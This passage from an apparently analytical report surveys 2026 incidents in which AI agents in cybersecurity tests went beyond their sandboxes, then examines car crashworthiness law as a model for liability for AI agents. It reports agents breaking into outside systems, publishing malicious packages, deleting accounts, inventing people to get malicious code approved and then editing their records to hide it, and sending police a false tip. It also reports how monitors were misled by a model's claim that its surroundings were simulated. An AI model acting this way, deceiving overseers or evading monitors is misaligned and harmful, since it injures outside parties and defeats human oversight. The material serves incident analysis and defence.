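OpenAI has since moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. It also requires software that monitors models' written reasoning in tests where capable models use tools. OpenAI had such software before the incident but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

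### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, so they could reach outside systems without breaking through any barrier.

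| Model | Harm | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database | A session time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied user data from a real company and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | The model stopped after recognising a real company |
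| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information | The agent used up its text allowance |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of these runs, each of which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Security systems at PyPI, the public registry that hosted the malicious package, removed the package within an hour.

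Limits on time and text ended two of the incidents even though nobody had detected them, but the limits were too high. Mythos 5 published its first malicious package about three quarters of the way through its 1,881 actions, so a limit at two thirds of that number would have ended the run before anyone could install the package. Such a limit would also cut off some legitimate long tasks.

The January incident has the easiest remedy, which is to give the agent a working way to end its run. The agent accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it could not finish the task. It tried to end the run, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it found an outside machine and broke into it.

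A working way to abandon the task would probably have prevented this. Anthropic later replayed parts of the internal research model's run with that option available and permitted. In replays that started when the model found that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. OpenAI's agents had no such option either. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

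Written boundaries helped less. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder inserted about which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. The shop's agent might take hundreds of turns to finish a job, so a warning at the start is a weak substitute for a permission that the database enforces.

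Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. The company has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that a sandbox is sealed before each test, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the agent while it works.

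### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor, also a language model, treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

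In this case, two layers failed for the same reason. Reading a model's reasoning can still help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written that it was causing harm. It therefore makes sense to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, and to investigate when either raises an alarm.

Another classifier, from the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise. A deployer that lets an agent do dangerous work will have the same difficulty, because the monitor must distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one that uses the same commands.

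### The UK institute's tests

The AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it carried out 122 test runs with the developers' hacking filters switched off. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who summarise the institute's findings, report 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Agents running on Mythos 5, which were tested in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which were tested in 35, took two.

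In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public examined it inside a sandbox, so the code did no harm.

Some of the institute's prompts were faulty and left agents with no permitted solution, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but with so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could be between about 5% and 14%.

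People outside the institute, who had not agreed to be part of the test, prevented the harm. This protection weakens quickly when an agent can approach many people. If each maintainer had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 20 of them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one who accepted. Capping messages to strangers, or requiring a person to approve each one, would return responsibility for preventing harm to the tester.

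### Slow stops and late discoveries

OpenAI's August plan described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a goal. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a run within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff stopped the run by hand hours later. This failure and the broken exit command at Anthropic are two cases in 2026 where a way of stopping an agent existed but did not work.

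A failed shutdown can cancel out most of the benefit of a fast alarm. Suppose the shop's agent corrupts 600 records a minute and an alarm goes off after five minutes. If the shutdown works immediately, the shop loses 3,000 records. If an engineer has to stop the agent by hand after three hours, the shop would lose 108,000 without the database's cap of 5,000, which applies whether or not the shutdown works. The shop should regularly test its stop switch on a running agent, just as it should test that its backups can be restored.

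In October, Anthropic disclosed that an agent had sent the police a false tip, which was discovered only weeks later. A faster shutdown would do little to limit this kind of harm, because a message takes only a moment to send, and after several weeks the police may already have questioned somebody. Holding such messages until a person has read them would disrupt little of an agent's work, because it should rarely have a reason to contact the police.

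### The cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | UK institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sandboxes that shared a service with internet access | None, because of a misconfiguration | None, on purpose |
| Credentials | One shared by many runs, others exposed online or stolen | Some taken from the systems the agents reached | Fake identities that an agent created |
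| Detection | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI on 19 July | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, months later | A maintainer challenged the agent |
| Stopping | Staff, five and a half hours after the alert | Limits on time and text, a system that stopped responding, and the model itself | The maintainer refused the code |
| Repair | Rebuilt systems and new keys, but no way to recall copied data | Package removed, affected organisations notified | Little to repair |

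Credentials mattered in nearly every case. The agents at Hugging Face started with 14 working user keys that people had left exposed in a public dataset. Narrower permissions and expiry dates would also have helped here, but whoever issues the key has to set them, since the agent's developer may not know the key exists.

### Failures of containment or of alignment

These incidents can be read as failures of ordinary security. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI case as more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in its July disclosure, describing them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had received false information and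 appeared to believe that their targets were simulated.

Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real, but did not significantly change what it did. The model abandoned its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the target was real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

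Differences between models also support the alignment explanation. Anthropic built a simulated test that models could solve only by going outside the systems they were permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The barriers were the same each time, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic had released a version of Mythos 5 without some of its alignment training, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now regards this as a mistake.

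The alignment reading is mostly about *p*, the chance of a failure, and the containment reading is mostly about *h*, the harm a failure does. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. That is good evidence for containment, since isolation would have worked whatever the models believed.

But the OpenAI case shows that the two are not independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and its barrier stops 99% of the agents that try to get out. About three agents escape if 30% try, and about eight if 82% try. Once one agent can tell the others how it escaped, the barrier may also stop working for them. A badly behaved model therefore raises *q*, the chance that the barrier fails, as well as *p*.

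The UK tests pose the strongest challenge to the view that containment is enough, because an agent that needs the internet for its work cannot be sealed off from it. Many commercial agents that email customers or publish code cannot be sealed off either. Their deployers can limit how many people the agent contacts and hold the riskiest messages, but they still depend on the model behaving reasonably within those limits. The newest models in Anthropic's test still caused serious harm in about a third of runs, so deployers should depend on the model's behavior as little as the job allows.

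### Who was in a position to prevent the harm

Lemieux and Abouzeid, who study crime and security at Georgetown University, coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. Besides the three groups of cases above, the incidents included agents that invented data, hid mistakes or fixed prices. For each incident, the researchers gave one rating for how sure they were that an agent had acted and another for how sure they were of the reason. In most incidents, they were confident that an agent had acted, but they gave the reason their highest rating only in pricing experiments by academics.

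They borrowed their way of dividing responsibility from criminology, which assigns preventive duties by position. Somebody controls the potential offender, somebody protects the target and somebody manages the place where they meet. For AI agents, this produces the following division:

- **Developers** control the model's training, the monitors and the rules for stopping a run. Lemieux and Abouzeid give them the main responsibility for most kinds of incident.
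- **Evaluation partners and deployers** control isolation and the statement of what is in scope. They share the main responsibility when a single agent crosses a boundary.
- **Operators**, who run a particular agent, answer for its instructions and permissions.
- **Platforms and the organisations attacked** can check accounts, restrict connections and act on alarms.
- **The AI system** has no responsibility for prevention, because it controls none of these conditions.

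The division helps to find measures that a study of the developer alone would miss, such as PyPI's quick removal of the package. It is less useful for deciding who should pay for them. Hugging Face could have responded sooner to its own alarm, but OpenAI's agents caused the break-in. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that being able to prevent harm does not by itself create a duty to do so. They also keep their division separate from blame and legal liability.

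The study cannot show which measures work best because it covers only publicly known incidents in which something went wrong, with no comparable cases where the barriers held. It also found that technical explanations, such as models learning to exploit flaws in how testers score them, often fit the facts as well as the criminological ones.

### What the laboratories choose to publish

Most of this record comes from the companies whose agents caused the harm. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure and changed its first account within six weeks. It has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but software did most of the scanning, and an earlier automated search had missed one incident in four.

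Outside investigators provide a partial check. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's incident. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's, with access to transcripts and employees. The UK institute is unusual in having published the number of runs both with and without unsanctioned actions.

Because the agents ran with reduced safeguards, the incidents are limited evidence of how the models behave for ordinary customers. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were testing their own safeguards, and they did so after they knew what to look for.

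Elected officials have had limited success in getting more information. In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container. Outsiders could use that figure and the total number of runs to estimate how often containment fails at a laboratory.

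## What car-crash law says about a duty to reduce injury

In the 1960s, American courts had to decide whether carmakers had a legal duty to limit injuries in crashes that their cars had not caused. Judges disagreed for roughly a decade before settling on the crashworthiness doctrine, under which carmakers do have that duty. The doctrine is the main court precedent for holding the maker of an AI agent responsible for how much harm a failure does.

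### Whether crashing is part of a car's use

Roy Evans died in 1964 when another car hit the side of the Chevrolet station wagon he was driving. General Motors had built the wagon on an X-shaped frame with no side rails, and his widow argued that side rails would have protected him. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges ruled against her. They accepted that a carmaker can foresee collisions, but held that the intended purpose of a car "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects". They reasoned that carmakers also know people sometimes drive into water, yet nobody expects them to fit cars with pontoons. They added that legislatures could require cars that were safe to crash if the public wanted them.

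Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. The solid shaft ran without a break from a point 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres to a position directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that a different design would have reduced or prevented his injuries, not that the shaft caused the collision. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Eighth Circuit revived it in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968).

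General Motors had conceded that a car must be reasonably safe for its intended use, so the dispute was about what that use included. The judges held that driving on crowded roads always carries some risk of a crash, and that collisions are "statistically inevitable". They cited an estimate published by William Haddon and a co-author that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A carmaker therefore had to take reasonable care in design "to minimize the effect of accidents", but did not have to make a car crash-proof or able to float. The court took its test of reasonable care from ordinary negligence law and used the same balancing as Learned Hand.

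The ruling established only that Larsen could take his claim to trial. When he did, the jury unanimously found for General Motors.

The law was unsettled for several years. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* describes a federal judge who predicted that Maryland would follow Larsen, but a Maryland appeals court then expressly rejected it. The state's highest court accepted crashworthiness claims in 1974, on ordinary negligence principles. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976), the Southern District of Indiana still quoted the passage about pontoons. On appeal the next year, the Seventh Circuit abandoned its own decision in Evans. By 1983, when the Court of Appeals of New Mexico decided *Duran v. GMC*, most courts that had considered the question had sided with Larsen.

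### What a microbus owes its passengers

Terri Lee Dreisonstok was sitting beside the driver of a 1968 Volkswagen microbus when it ran into a telephone pole at 40 miles an hour or more, badly injuring her leg. Volkswagen had put the front seats close to the nose of the van to leave more room for passengers and cargo. The trial judge found the design negligent because a 1966 mid-sized Ford would have had enough space in front to keep the pole from reaching the passengers.

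The Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G* (1974) reversed that decision. Its judges assumed that Larsen's rule applied, but held that a foreseeable crash does not create a duty to protect people from it in all circumstances. The risk also has to be unreasonable, which depends on several things:

- **The type of vehicle.** A court should compare a microbus with other vans, just as nobody expects a convertible to protect people in a rollover as well as a hardtop does.
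- **The price.** A carmaker need not adopt a change that adds much to the cost and little to safety, but must adopt one that reduces the danger "at no substantial increase in price".
- **The crash itself.** At 40 miles an hour, the judges thought, no practical design of 1968 could have prevented severe injuries.

Volkswagen also had unchallenged evidence that its van had at least as much crash space as other vans of its kind. In a later truck case, *Wooten v. White Trucks*, the court described *Dreisonstok* as a middle course between the unworldliness of *Evans* and the fear that *Larsen* would turn every car into an "amphibious tank".

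A coding agent with a shell resembles the microbus in that people buy it for the feature that makes it riskier, which is its broad access. A court following Dreisonstok would compare it with other coding agents, and would not fault it for being riskier than an assistant that can only read a calendar. This gives makers a good defence against demands to remove the shell, but a poor one for leaving out a backup that the agent cannot reach, because such a backup costs little and does not make the agent less useful.

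The Fourth Circuit also relied on how obvious the microbus's weakness was. Anyone in the front seat could see how little of the vehicle was in front of them. An agent's dangers are often much less visible. PocketOS, for example, did not know that a token on its machine could delete its live database.

### Separating the enhanced injury from the rest

The Eighth Circuit held that carmakers owe damages only for the part of a crash injury "over and above" what would probably have happened with a reasonable design. General Motors objected that nobody could work out that part. The judges replied that juries already divide up losses in other kinds of case, and that the difficulty was no reason to leave an injured person without compensation.

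Later courts disagreed about who should lose when the evidence does not show how much of an injury the defect caused. The *Duran* decision is a harsh example. Lorraine Duran was riding in the back of a Chevrolet van when it skidded in heavy rain and rolled over. The roof came in by about 13 inches, and the metal frame above the rear door hit her head, leaving her paralysed from the chest down. A jury awarded $1.7 million. Her experts had testified that faulty welds and some missing metal strips, which cost $2.25 each, let the roof come in further than it should have, but they could not estimate how much further. The judges assumed it was at least 1.3 inches.

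They set the verdict aside. Duran's medical expert had compared her injuries with what would have happened if the roof had not buckled at all. The right comparison was with a sound van, whose roof would still have come in by nearly a foot. The Court of Appeals of New Mexico took this standard from a 1976 case, *Huddell v. Levin*, which requires the injured person to prove what injuries the safer design would have left. (The state's supreme court revised another part of the *Duran* ruling in 1995, when it allowed crashworthiness claims without proof of negligence.)

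The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took a different view in section 16 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A Restatement does not bind courts, but many follow it. Section 16 first requires the injured person to prove that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in making the harm worse. If the evidence shows how much harm the defect added, the seller is liable only for that amount. Otherwise, the seller is liable for all the harm, although state law may let it split the damages with others at fault, such as a careless driver. Duran might have lost her verdict even under this rule, because her experts never established that the extra inch made her injury worse.

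The same calculation works for the online shop. Suppose a company sold the shop its agent with no cap on changes to the database, and an attacker's planted instruction makes the agent ruin 36,000 records, causing the $10 million loss described earlier. If a reasonable design would have stopped the agent at 5,000 records, about $1.4 million of the loss would have happened anyway. The seller owes the other $8.6 million, which is the enhanced injury. Whoever was responsible for the failure itself owes the remaining $1.4 million, though it may not be possible to find them.

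The result depends heavily on which cap counts as reasonable.

| Cap in the reasonable design | Loss that would have happened anyway | Enhanced injury |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records | $0.03 million | $9.97 million |
| 5,000 records | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |
| 20,000 records | $5.6 million | $4.4 million |

A shop whose legitimate jobs often change 4,000 records could hardly argue for a cap of 100 records per job. The seller would argue for 20,000, and each side would call witnesses to testify about ordinary use.

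Now suppose the agent leaks the 36,000 records instead, and criminals use some of them to commit $2 million of fraud. A cap would have limited the leak to the first 5,000 records. If logs record the order in which the records left, investigators may be able to match each fraud to a record and divide the loss. Without logs, the seller owes the whole $2 million under section 16 if the shop can show that the larger leak led to more fraud, but owes nothing under *Huddell*.

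Section 16 is the better rule for agents because the seller is usually the one who could have built in the logging. Under *Huddell*, a seller would benefit from keeping poor records.

### The case against the doctrine

Hoenig and Werber (1971) made the fullest early case against Larsen in *Automobile Crashworthiness*. Werber taught law. Hoenig was a practising lawyer who later represented Volkswagen in Dreisonstok, where the judges quoted the article.

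Their main complaint was that the Eighth Circuit had confused foreseeing harm with having a duty to prevent it. A knife maker can foresee cut fingers, but nobody thinks it should pay for them. Cars crash in nearly every conceivable way, so a carmaker liable for every foreseeable crash would in effect insure everyone who got into one. The Fourth Circuit accepted much of this argument, but used it to limit the duty rather than abolish it. A carmaker that has to guard only against unreasonable risks is not an insurer. The jury that found for General Motors after the Larsen ruling seems to have recognized this distinction.

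Hoenig and Werber also argued that "safe" has no definite meaning in a collision. They said that a jury looks at one crash in hindsight and forgets the others a car has to withstand, and that measures that help in one kind of accident can make another kind worse. Their prediction was good. The *Duran* opinion describes one case in which the injured person claimed that a windscreen should have popped out, and another in which the injured person claimed that it should have stayed in. Agent makers could face equally contradictory demands. One jury might blame a company because its agent kept running after an alarm, while another might blame a company because an automatic stop left a payroll half paid.

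They left the matter to Congress, which had passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. Regulators can test many designs and set a standard in advance, so that a manufacturer knows what it has to do. But under the Act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Eighth Circuit took this to mean that Congress intended the standards and common law to work together. In a sensible compromise, the New Mexico judges adopted the doctrine but wanted juries to judge designs by federal and industry standards where these existed.

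Finally, Hoenig and Werber argued that buyers know collisions are dangerous and can choose a sturdier car. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the general risk of driving a small car. It is much less persuasive for a hidden fault like Larsen's steering shaft, and it does not apply to people who did not choose the car.

### Choi's crashworthy code

The legal scholar Bryan Choi extended the doctrine to software in *Crashworthy Code* (2019). He was writing about self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices, whose errors can kill people. He argued that lawyers would never agree on who should pay for those errors while they held software to a standard of "crashproof" code.

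No programmer can meet that standard. A large program can be in so many states that nobody can check them all, and more testing does not guarantee that the remaining errors are subtle. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, quotes Choi's warning that a careful company could still end up "with errors so basic a jury would be appalled". A jury therefore learns little about a company's care from a software failure, even if the bug looks stupid afterwards. Choi concluded that damages for failing to prevent crashes would slow the introduction of useful machines without improving their software.

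He proposed that courts ask the narrower question of whether the manufacturer built in adequate fault tolerance. Fault tolerance means the known techniques for keeping a system safe after part of it has failed, such as a separate monitor that shuts down a motor when the main program freezes. Courts would examine the period from the start of the software error to the end of the crash. For the shop's agent, a court would start from the first harmful deletion. It would ask which limits and backups were available when the company designed the product, what they would have cost, and how much of the loss they would have prevented. Nobody would have to explain why the model deleted the table, which is often impossible.

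Courts can examine fault tolerance, but experts may disagree about it. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over the crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that two software experts testified that the car's code was full of bugs and that its fail-safes had gaps. One of them thought that a critical task in the engine software had stopped running, so the driver could not control the throttle. But according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), this expert called one of the fail-safes unreliable without giving a specific reason, although it had worked in every test he discussed.

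Other scholars would rather keep crash prevention as an issue in the legal case. Rustad (2023) favours strict liability for defective driverless-car software, which would make the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. Bryant Walker Smith thinks existing product liability law, though imperfect, is probably adequate for automated driving. If so, there is less need for a special approach.

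A more serious difficulty, at least for agents, is that even if failures are inevitable, they may be more likely in some models than in others. In Anthropic's simulated test, some models did serious harm far more often than others behind the same barriers. A court that judged only fault tolerance would treat them all alike. Choi's approach is therefore more convincing as an addition to liability for defects in the model itself than as a replacement for it. It would let an injured person recover the enhanced part of a loss even if they had no hope of proving that the model was defective.

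### What made cars safer

About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, according to the Larsen opinion. *Driven to Safety* (2017), a report by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, puts the number for 2015 at 35,092. Americans drove roughly three and a half times as far in 2015, so deaths per mile fell by about four fifths. Better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care all contributed.

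Changes to the cars themselves still saved many lives. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States since 1960. Seat belts accounted for more than half. Steering columns that collapse in a crash, which are designed to prevent injuries like Larsen's, had saved about 80,000.

The role of lawsuits is less clear. General Motors began fitting collapsible columns in its 1967 models, and regulators required them in new cars from January 1968, about two months before the Eighth Circuit ruled. The ruling cannot have caused that change, although fear of such rulings may have helped. John Graham studied the history of several safety features for a 1991 Brookings Institution book and found little evidence that the growth of liability had been necessary for their adoption. He gave more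 credit to regulation, consumer demand and engineers' professional standards.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the first federal car safety standards had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Most later researchers have found a much smaller effect. A similar worry is that a deployer with a good cap will become careless about leaks.

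Consumer testing probably helped too. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began publishing ratings from a new frontal crash test. Few early models did well, but within about a decade nearly all new ones did, although no law required them to pass that test. Makers might have improved their cars anyway, but the ratings did reflect safety on real roads. The institute found that drivers of cars with its top rating were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest.

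This evidence supports standards and public tests more strongly than it supports lawsuits. Unlike standards and tests, though, courts could compensate people after a crash.

### Outsiders instead of occupants

Larsen and Dreisonstok were both inside the vehicles that injured them. The people an agent harms are often outsiders, such as a shop's customers or the companies whose systems the laboratories' agents entered. The Eighth Circuit suggested that the duty may also be owed to outsiders when it mentioned users "and perhaps others injured as an incident of that use".

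Courts have disagreed on whether carmakers owe a duty to people outside their vehicles. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), a man sued after a Chevrolet travelling at about 115 miles an hour rear-ended the car he was in. He argued that General Motors should not have built and advertised a car that could go so fast. The majority rejected his claim, relying on Evans. Judge Kiley dissented, as he had in Evans, arguing that the injured man was an innocent bystander and that the driver had used the car's speed exactly as the maker designed it to be used. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc*, another court cited Larsen in finding that a duty extended to someone injured by a parked bus, since children could be expected to play near one.

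A 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco was closer to an agent's failure. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen points out that Cruise itself took the position that its vehicles owe other road users a duty of care. The dragging is a clear case of enhanced injury to an outsider, caused by what the software did after the first impact.

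Some limits in Dreisonstok are weaker when the victim is an outsider. A person who buys a cheap van accepts less protection in return for space and a lower price. The shop's customers made no such bargain over its agent and probably do not know it has one. But judges may hesitate to recognise a duty to so many people, because one agent with internet access can affect strangers anywhere, while a carmaker can roughly predict who will be near its cars.

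The two situations also differ in who causes the first event. The carmaker in a crashworthiness case usually had nothing to do with the collision, so it was fair to hold it liable only for the added harm. An agent's developer may have supplied both the model that failed and the tools that made the failure worse. If an injured person can prove that the model was defective, the developer may owe the whole loss, and the court need not separate out the added harm.

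### Lost data and the missing crash test

Larsen and Duran had bodily injuries, which negligence law has always covered. American courts are much less willing to let people recover purely financial losses from a company with which they have no contract. A deleted customer table may count only as a financial loss, which is why Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, among others, wants courts to widen the duty of care. But damage to data is often easier to divide than damage to a body. No expert could say what the last inch of roof did to Lorraine Duran's spine, whereas a database log can show which records an agent ruined and in what order.

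The largest gap in the analogy may be that AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the crash test. A car crash test fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummy, so anyone can compare two cars. It also gives a jury better evidence than two experts who contradict each other. Software in general has been a discouraging precedent. Choi (2022), in *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards*, describes the search for such standards as stalled and doubts that handing it to a federal agency would solve the problem.

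A basic test would not be hard to design. Testers could connect each product, with its default settings, to an identical copy of an invented shop. They could then replace the model with a simple program that sends a fixed series of harmful commands, much as a crash dummy replaces a driver. They would score each product on the number of records lost, the time until something stopped the program, and the share of the records that the product restored. Because every product would face the same commands, one with weak barriers could not score well just because its model behaves well.

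Such a test has two weaknesses. A deployer can change an agent's permissions on the first day, whereas a car leaves the factory with its seat belts fitted, so a good score for the default settings might mean little in use. The dummy program also would not look for a way around the barriers, unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face. Testers would need a second round with a capable model trying to get out, and its results would go out of date with each new model.

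## Whether present law could require damage-limiting design for AI agents

A crash test for agents would help people in court only if they had a legal claim to bring. Suppose the online shop also prints customers' photographs on lampshades. Its coding agent mistakes the live database and picture folder for test data and deletes both, along with the only backup, which the same credential let it delete. One customer loses the only copies of her family photographs and the record of $300 in store credit. Another, an interior designer, loses drawings for a paying client.

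The store credit is simple, because the shop still owes the money under its contract if the customer can prove the amount. The photographs and drawings are harder. As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law imposes a general duty to design AI agents so that their failures do little harm. Several existing laws come close in particular situations, and whether they help depends mostly on who suffered the loss and what kind it was.

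### What the customer has to prove in negligence

In the United States, the customer would probably start with a negligence claim against the shop. She would have to prove that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. Carelessness and causation are fairly easy to prove here. A backup in a separate account costs little, so leaving it out fails Hand's test, and the shop could have restored everything from that backup. Her whole loss is therefore enhanced injury, and the court doesn't have to separate out losses that a backup wouldn't have prevented.

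If she also sues the company that sold the agent, the company may reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular confusion. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts should reject this defence. Developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to understand, so the resulting unpredictability should not excuse them. When deciding whether a duty exists, courts should ask only whether the *category* of harm was foreseeable, and accept that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu summarises, would apply a similarly broad test to remoteness.

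A claim that a company failed to limit damage requires less proof of foreseeability than a claim that it failed to prevent it. The customer only has to show that agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't, not that anyone could have predicted this deletion. A company would struggle to deny that agents do this after the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, and after security agencies in five countries told organisations to assume that agents may misbehave.

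It may be harder to prove that a developer was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects injured people to have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms about reasonable practice are still forming. Existing customs are not demanding. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR told Congress that many leading developers control the models they test mainly by prompting them or having other AI systems monitor them. A developer could argue that it did what its competitors did, though that argument failed for the tugboat owners without radios.

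The customer may also be unable to inspect how the model works. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as they might if a driverless car ran a red light. Ramakrishnan proposes a formal version of this, a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, or does something closely resembling a crime, the case would go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

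### Financial losses and contract limits

Even a careless company may owe nothing if the loss is purely financial. The economic loss rule generally stops people from recovering such losses in negligence when nobody was hurt and none of their property was damaged. The rule limits liability for losses that can spread very widely. In 2019, for example, California's supreme court applied it to bar negligence claims against a gas company by businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

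Abungu's proposal would not help the shop's customers, because it covers only personal injury. One of Abungu's examples is a hospital agent that wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, after which the patient dies. American law already compensates that kind of harm. If the same agent deleted a patient's allergy record and a doctor then gave the patient the wrong drug, the injury would be bodily even though the agent had damaged only data.

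The photograph customer could argue that the shop owed her a duty to look after what she gave it. Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), allowing employees to sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole personal data it had required them to provide. The argument is weaker against a developer that the customer never dealt with.

She could also argue that her photographs were property, so that their destruction was more than a financial loss. American courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about whether losing data counts as physical damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming from computers' memory as physical damage, but in 2003 a California appeals court held that a company's lost database was not a physical loss. Her claim to the photographs is stronger than her claim to the shop's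 records about her.

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury, but only when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into Hugging Face meets that condition, but confusing two folders does not, so the customer might prove carelessness under the malfunction doctrine and still lose because of the economic loss rule. PocketOS falls somewhere between, because an employee who searched for an unrelated token and used it to delete a storage volume might well have committed a wrong, but the agent was apparently trying to fix a fault.

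When the shop sues the seller, the obstacle may be their contract, since software contracts commonly limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the shop pays $24,000 a year, it would recover less than 0.3% of the $8.6 million enhanced injury in the earlier example. Courts in many states will not enforce such limits for gross negligence, which means extreme carelessness. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had disabled computers around the world the previous July. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and alleged that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly before releasing it.

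The shop's contract with the seller does not bind the customers, who never signed it. The customers may therefore have a better claim against the seller than the shop has, if the economic loss rule does not bar their claim.

### Whether an agent is a product

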